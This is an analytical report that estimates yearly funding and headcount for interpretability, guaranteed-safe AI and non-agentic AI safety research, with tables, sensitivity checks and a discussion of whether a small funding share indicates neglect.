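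Cognitive emulation, a proposal from the London company Conjecture, is closer in spirit to non-agentic design. Conjecture wanted to build AI that reasons in steps like a person's, so that people could follow its reasoning and know the limits of its abilities. Such a system would be easier to control, but it could still pursue goals, as people do. The proposal doesn't require a system without goals, so the total for non-agentic design excludes Conjecture's staff. A broader definition of the field, such as "alternatives to autonomous agents", would include them.

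Most non-agentic AI research outside LawZero is academic work by people who also have other projects, and there is no good basis for a precise count of them. LawZero has about 84% of the field's researchers if the others amount to 5 full-time equivalents, and about 73% if they amount to 10. It has close to 100% of the identifiable funding.

The field's growth from 15 to 40 staff reflects hiring at one nonprofit, so it doesn't show that researchers elsewhere have become more interested in AI without goals.

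## What split results when the figures are put on one basis?

Interpretability gets about 70% of the money that can be traced to the three fields, non-agentic design about 17% and guaranteed-safe AI about 13%. The total is roughly $120 million a year, at the rate of spending around the start of 2026. These shares depend most on whether companies that sell machine-checked mathematics and verified code count as guaranteed-safe AI. If they do, that field's share rises to about half and interpretability's falls to 41%.

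### From commitments to yearly spending

The largest sums for the two design approaches cover more than one year. The conversions below assume that each recipient spends evenly over the period and that a pound is worth $1.30.

| Money | Sum | Has to last | Per year | Per year in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, whole programme | £59M | 3.5 years | £16.9M | $21.9M |
| Safeguarded AI without the cybersecurity call | £39M | 3.5 years | £11.1M | $14.5M |
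| LawZero's launch money | $30M | 1.5 years | $20M | $20M |

The second row has the better figure for guaranteed-safe AI, for the reasons in the discussion of ARIA's change of direction. That figure would be too low if Ammann's team paused the cybersecurity call or closed it early.

The 18-month figure for LawZero is Bengio's estimate, which Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) also reported. The table excludes the C$300 million from Canada and Germany because it came later and has no published schedule.

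### What does a researcher cost?

The large AI companies don't publish interpretability budgets, so an estimate has to multiply the number of researchers by the cost of each. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, did this for all the safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture. It doubled the average salary to cover benefits, offices, computing and other costs, and arrived at a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

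The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits' tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mostly theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI. Redwood's ratio also varies by year: it was 2.5 in 2022 and 3.8 in 2023, based on the figures in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

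Tax returns can also give a cost per person directly. Redwood had 38 employees in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, and spent $12.8 million. Transluce's first return, available on Siviq, covers only 217 days of 2024, so its $1.7 million of spending needs scaling up to a full year. Timaeus received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to the grantmaker Manifund's post *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

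| Organisation | Year | Cost per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2022 | $336,000 | All expenses, 38 employees |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | $325,000 | All expenses, 9 FTEs |
| Transluce | 2024 | $407,000 | All expenses, 7 employees |
| Transluce | 2024 | $291,000 | The same, without information technology |
| Timaeus | 2025 | $438,000 | Both grants, 8 FTEs, if they covered one year |

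Each row has a flaw. Redwood's costs for 2022 include staff who ran Constellation, a shared office for safety researchers. Its 2024 return shows only $742,000 in salaries, about what three named employees earned, so dividing expenses by the people on the payroll would give almost $1 million per person. The table instead uses the 9 FTEs from Arb Research's 2024 survey, on the assumption that Redwood paid those not on the payroll another way. Some of Transluce's seven employees may have joined late in the year, which would make its true cost per FTE higher. The Timaeus figure is more than double the $195,000 calculated earlier from a single grant.

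A reasonable figure for a nonprofit is around $300,000 per FTE, excluding computing costs. Companies pay far more. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability* offered a base salary of $315,000–560,000, while *Timaeus is hiring researchers and engineers* gives starting salaries of $70,000–140,000. At the midpoints, the Anthropic salary is about four times the Timaeus salary.

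For the companies, multiplying the midpoint of Anthropic's advertised salary range by MIRI's ratio of 1.6 gives $700,000 per researcher. MIRI's ratio suits this purpose because theoretical work needs little computing. Adding only 30% for benefits and taxes to the bottom of the salary range gives a low estimate of $410,000, and doubling the top gives a high estimate of $1.12 million. Even the high estimate may be too low, because it leaves out company shares and because another copy of the advertisement, on Built In SF, gives a range of $350,000–850,000.

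Computing costs are harder to estimate. Transluce spent $483,000 on information technology, which was 28% of its total spending and about $116,000 per employee over a full year, but that figure may include ordinary software. No comparable figure exists for the large companies, whose researchers probably use much more computing.

### The combined table

The last figure needed for the companies is their number of interpretability researchers. McAleese's figure for Anthropic is 40 FTEs, and DeepMind's sparse autoencoder report has eight authors. That makes 48, or 50 with a small allowance for OpenAI. At $700,000 each, 50 researchers cost $35 million a year.

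For charities, McAleese's table lists six nonprofit and university interpretability groups with 44 FTEs in total, which cost about $13 million at $300,000 per FTE. That is within the $6–28 million range given by applying the charitable sample's shares (1.8–7.9%) to Coefficient Giving's $351 million. The investors' figures come from the startup estimates, which spread each funding round over three years and assign half of it to research.

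In the table below, "measured" means a published sum divided by a published period. "Estimated" means the figure also depends on a guess about staff, costs or the share spent on research.

| Field | Companies | Investors | Charities | Governments | Total of known cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $35M, estimated | $36M, estimated | $13M, estimated | Unknown | $84M |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Unknown | $1.7M, estimated | Unknown | $14.5M, measured | $16M |
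| Non-agentic design | Unknown | Unknown | $20M, measured | Unknown | $20M |

Only two of the twelve cells are measured, and both are based on planned rather than actual spending. Six are unknown and are counted as zero in the totals.

Of the unknown cells, government funding for interpretability is the most likely to contain a substantial sum. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project made 60 grants in its first round, and the institute puts total support at £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. If a quarter of that went to interpretability over two years, it would add about $4 million a year and raise the field's share by one percentage point. The US National Science Foundation also had a $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024, which covered reverse-engineering of trained models among other subjects. A quarter of that money came from Open Philanthropy and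 could easily be counted twice.

The charity column would be different if it recorded awards instead of spending. Donors gave Transluce $6.9 million in 2024, four times what it spent that year.

The $20 million figure for LawZero may be too high. Assuming steady growth, its staff averaged about 27 people over the first 13 months. At Transluce's cost per employee, including computing, a staff of that size would cost about $11 million a year. LawZero may need more computing than Transluce did, or its launch money may last longer than Bengio expected.

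The totals are also inconsistent because the budgets of ARIA, LawZero and Goodfire include computing costs, while the estimate for the large companies mostly excludes them. If each company researcher used $700,000 of computing a year, counting it would raise interpretability's share from 70% to 77%.

### Narrow, middle and wide definitions

| Field | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $42M (67%) | $84M (70%) | $120M (47%) |
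| Guaranteed-safe AI | $11M (17%) | $16M (13%) | $108M (43%) |
| Non-agentic design | $10M (16%) | $20M (17%) | $25M (10%) |
| **Total** | **$63M** | **$120M** | **$253M** |

The narrow definition of interpretability covers only mechanistic work. It includes 25 people at Anthropic (its 2024 team plus vacancies), half of the research at Goodfire and Tilde, and four small groups with 21 FTEs. The wide definition starts from Arb Research's low-end total of 384 FTEs, or about 310 after the correction for double counting. The middle estimate already includes the cost of 132 of them, including those at startups. The other 178 probably work mostly at universities, and at an assumed $200,000 each they add $36 million.

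For guaranteed-safe AI, the narrow figure includes only the ARIA calls that remained from the original plan. The wide figure includes the whole ARIA programme and all four companies that sell proofs or verified code.

The narrow figure for non-agentic design leaves out half of LawZero's money, on the assumption that this half goes to the guardrail based on existing language models. The wide figure adds 10 academics and Conjecture's 10 FTEs.

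Interpretability has about the same share under the narrow and middle definitions because all three fields shrink together. But an analyst may define some fields more strictly than others. Interpretability has 24% of the money if it is defined narrowly and the other two fields widely, and 85% if it is defined widely and the other two narrowly. Anyone quoting a share should therefore give the definitions of all three fields.

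### Which assumption matters most?

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the middle estimate and keeps the rest.

| Change | Interpretability | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 13% |
| Company researchers: 26 to 85 instead of 50 | 65–75% | 11–16% |
| Cost of each: $410,000 to $1.12M | 66–74% | 11–15% |
| 18% of interpretability work counted twice | 66% | 15% |
| LawZero spends $11M a year | 76% | 15% |
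| LawZero moved into guaranteed-safe AI | 70% | 30% |
| ARIA's cybersecurity call included | 66% | 18% |
| All four proof and verified-code companies included | 41% | 49% |

How verification work is counted changes the result far more than anything else. Uncertainty about company staffing changes interpretability's share by only about five percentage points in either direction, and the companies could resolve it by publishing one number each. The low end of that range uses Anthropic's 18 team members in 2024 and DeepMind's eight authors. The high end counts all the technical safety staff in McAleese's figures for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as interpretability researchers.

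Overlap between research agendas also has little effect on interpretability's share. Overlap between fields matters more for the other two, since moving LawZero from non-agentic design to guaranteed-safe AI more than doubles guaranteed-safe AI's share and leaves non-agentic design with nothing. Using an exchange rate of $1.20 or $1.40 to the pound changes interpretability's share by less than one percentage point.

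Large awards from 2026 could change the split more than most of these assumptions do. Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, has a $108 million grant from Coefficient Giving, plus another $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Spread over an assumed three years, the $108 million alone comes to $36 million a year, as much as investors put into interpretability research.

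Resolution's base grant is best left unassigned, because its research covers several fields and involves no verifier. The launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, lists singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how networks learn), heuristic arguments about what models know, and Scientist AI among Resolution's interests. Resolution's founders hope to prove that certain training methods would become safe given enough time and data, but they don't aim to prove this for actual neural networks. Counting the whole grant as interpretability would raise that field's share to 77%, while counting it as guaranteed-safe AI would raise that field's share to 33% and cut interpretability's to 54%.

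Resolution also absorbed Timaeus in 2026, so a new count by organisation might show eight fewer FTEs in interpretability even if the same people continued the same research.

The government money for LawZero would have a larger effect. If it were paid evenly over five years, it would raise non-agentic design's share of the total to 39% and lower interpretability's to 52%.

### People compared with money

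| Measure | Interpretability | Guaranteed-safe AI | Non-agentic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs, McAleese's count | 92% | 1% | 8% |
| FTEs, Arb Research's count (geometric means) | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| FTEs, combined estimate | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Money, middle definition | 70% | 13% | 17% |

Interpretability has more than 90% of the people in both published headcounts, but 70% of the money. Most of this gap comes from how people were counted, so it isn't good evidence that the design approaches are generously funded for their size. McAleese counts one FTE for guaranteed-safe AI, which leaves out nearly everyone ARIA pays, and both counts predate most of LawZero's hiring. Arb Research also counts many university interpretability researchers whose funding isn't in the money table.

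The combined estimate is meant to correct for this. It uses the 132 interpretability FTEs funded by the spending in the money table, 32 for guaranteed-safe AI (the geometric mean of Arb Research's range of 10 to 100), and an estimated 27 researchers at LawZero in July 2026. The resulting split in people is similar to the split in money. This is partly luck, since the guaranteed-safe AI figure could have been anywhere in Arb's range. Inferring that figure from ARIA's budget would have been worse, because it would have made the comparison between people and money circular.

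Some of the remaining difference is probably real. The combined estimate implies about $640,000 per FTE in interpretability, $740,000 in non-agentic design and $500,000 in guaranteed-safe AI, where many of the researchers are mathematicians at universities. Within interpretability, the figure ranges from $300,000 at nonprofits to roughly $1 million at startups. For a funder who wants more research time for the same money, these costs are more useful than the field's share.

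### Does a small share show neglect?

Funders often treat a small field as neglected, on the theory that the first few researchers take the most valuable questions. By that reasoning, an extra $1 million should achieve more in guaranteed-safe AI, which gets $16 million a year, than in interpretability, which gets $84 million.

There is a good case for this reading. The programme that Ammann now runs first invited theory proposals in 2024, and it justified the spending partly on the grounds that very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees. The field's size also depends on chance facts about its funders, such as whom ARIA chose as programme director and what Open Philanthropy's grant evaluators had expertise in. Interpretability also has commercial backers, who would pay for some of it even if they had no concern for safety. If funders never carefully compared the fields,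 the present shares are weak evidence of which is more promising.

Early money can also matter a great deal. According to Manifund's post, Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from people who make grants on Manifund's behalf, and its founder says the money let the research begin months earlier. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, and so calculates that Timaeus's 2023 funding "returned" 53 times its value. But this measures success by how much a later funder gave, and Manifund chose the example after seeing how it turned out. A fair test would include the small projects that received early money in 2023 and failed.

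One argument against treating a small share as neglect is that informed people may have looked at the field and decided against it. ARIA cancelled its own £18 million award because commercial models were improving so quickly. Money for proof-writing AI may therefore be plentiful, even though hardly any of it appears under guaranteed-safe AI in the middle estimate.

The other serious objection is a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution's founders say a lack of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks in using new funding, and they concede that their own hiring may make it worse. In a field with few qualified people, a new grant may mostly raise salaries or draw someone away from a similar project.

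In a hypothetical case, a field with $16 million a year already employs all 30 people who can do its central work, so the next $1 million would go to managers and to training that takes three years to produce a researcher. A field with $84 million has just turned away ten well-qualified applicants and could hire three of them this year with another $1 million. The next million is better spent on the larger field, at least in the short term. If the smaller field were turning applicants away instead, the next million would be better spent there, even though the two fields' shares of funding would be the same.

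Equal shares wouldn't be a sensible target either, because a field of theorists needs less computing and can be fully funded on a much smaller budget.

Given these objections, a small share is at most a reason to investigate. For guaranteed-safe AI, the argument from neglect is more convincing for particular tasks than for the whole field. Investors are already paying for faster proofs, but they have much less reason to pay for world models of power grids or hospitals, or for an institution to contain a dangerous system, as ARIA once wanted. For non-agentic design, the argument has weakened since September 2026. If the government money arrives soon, the pace of hiring is likely to limit LawZero's research more than funding does.

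A funder can get better evidence by asking the groups how many qualified applicants they rejected last year for lack of money and what they would do with another £1 million. This would take only weeks, because the funder would need to contact just one nonprofit and a few dozen ARIA projects.
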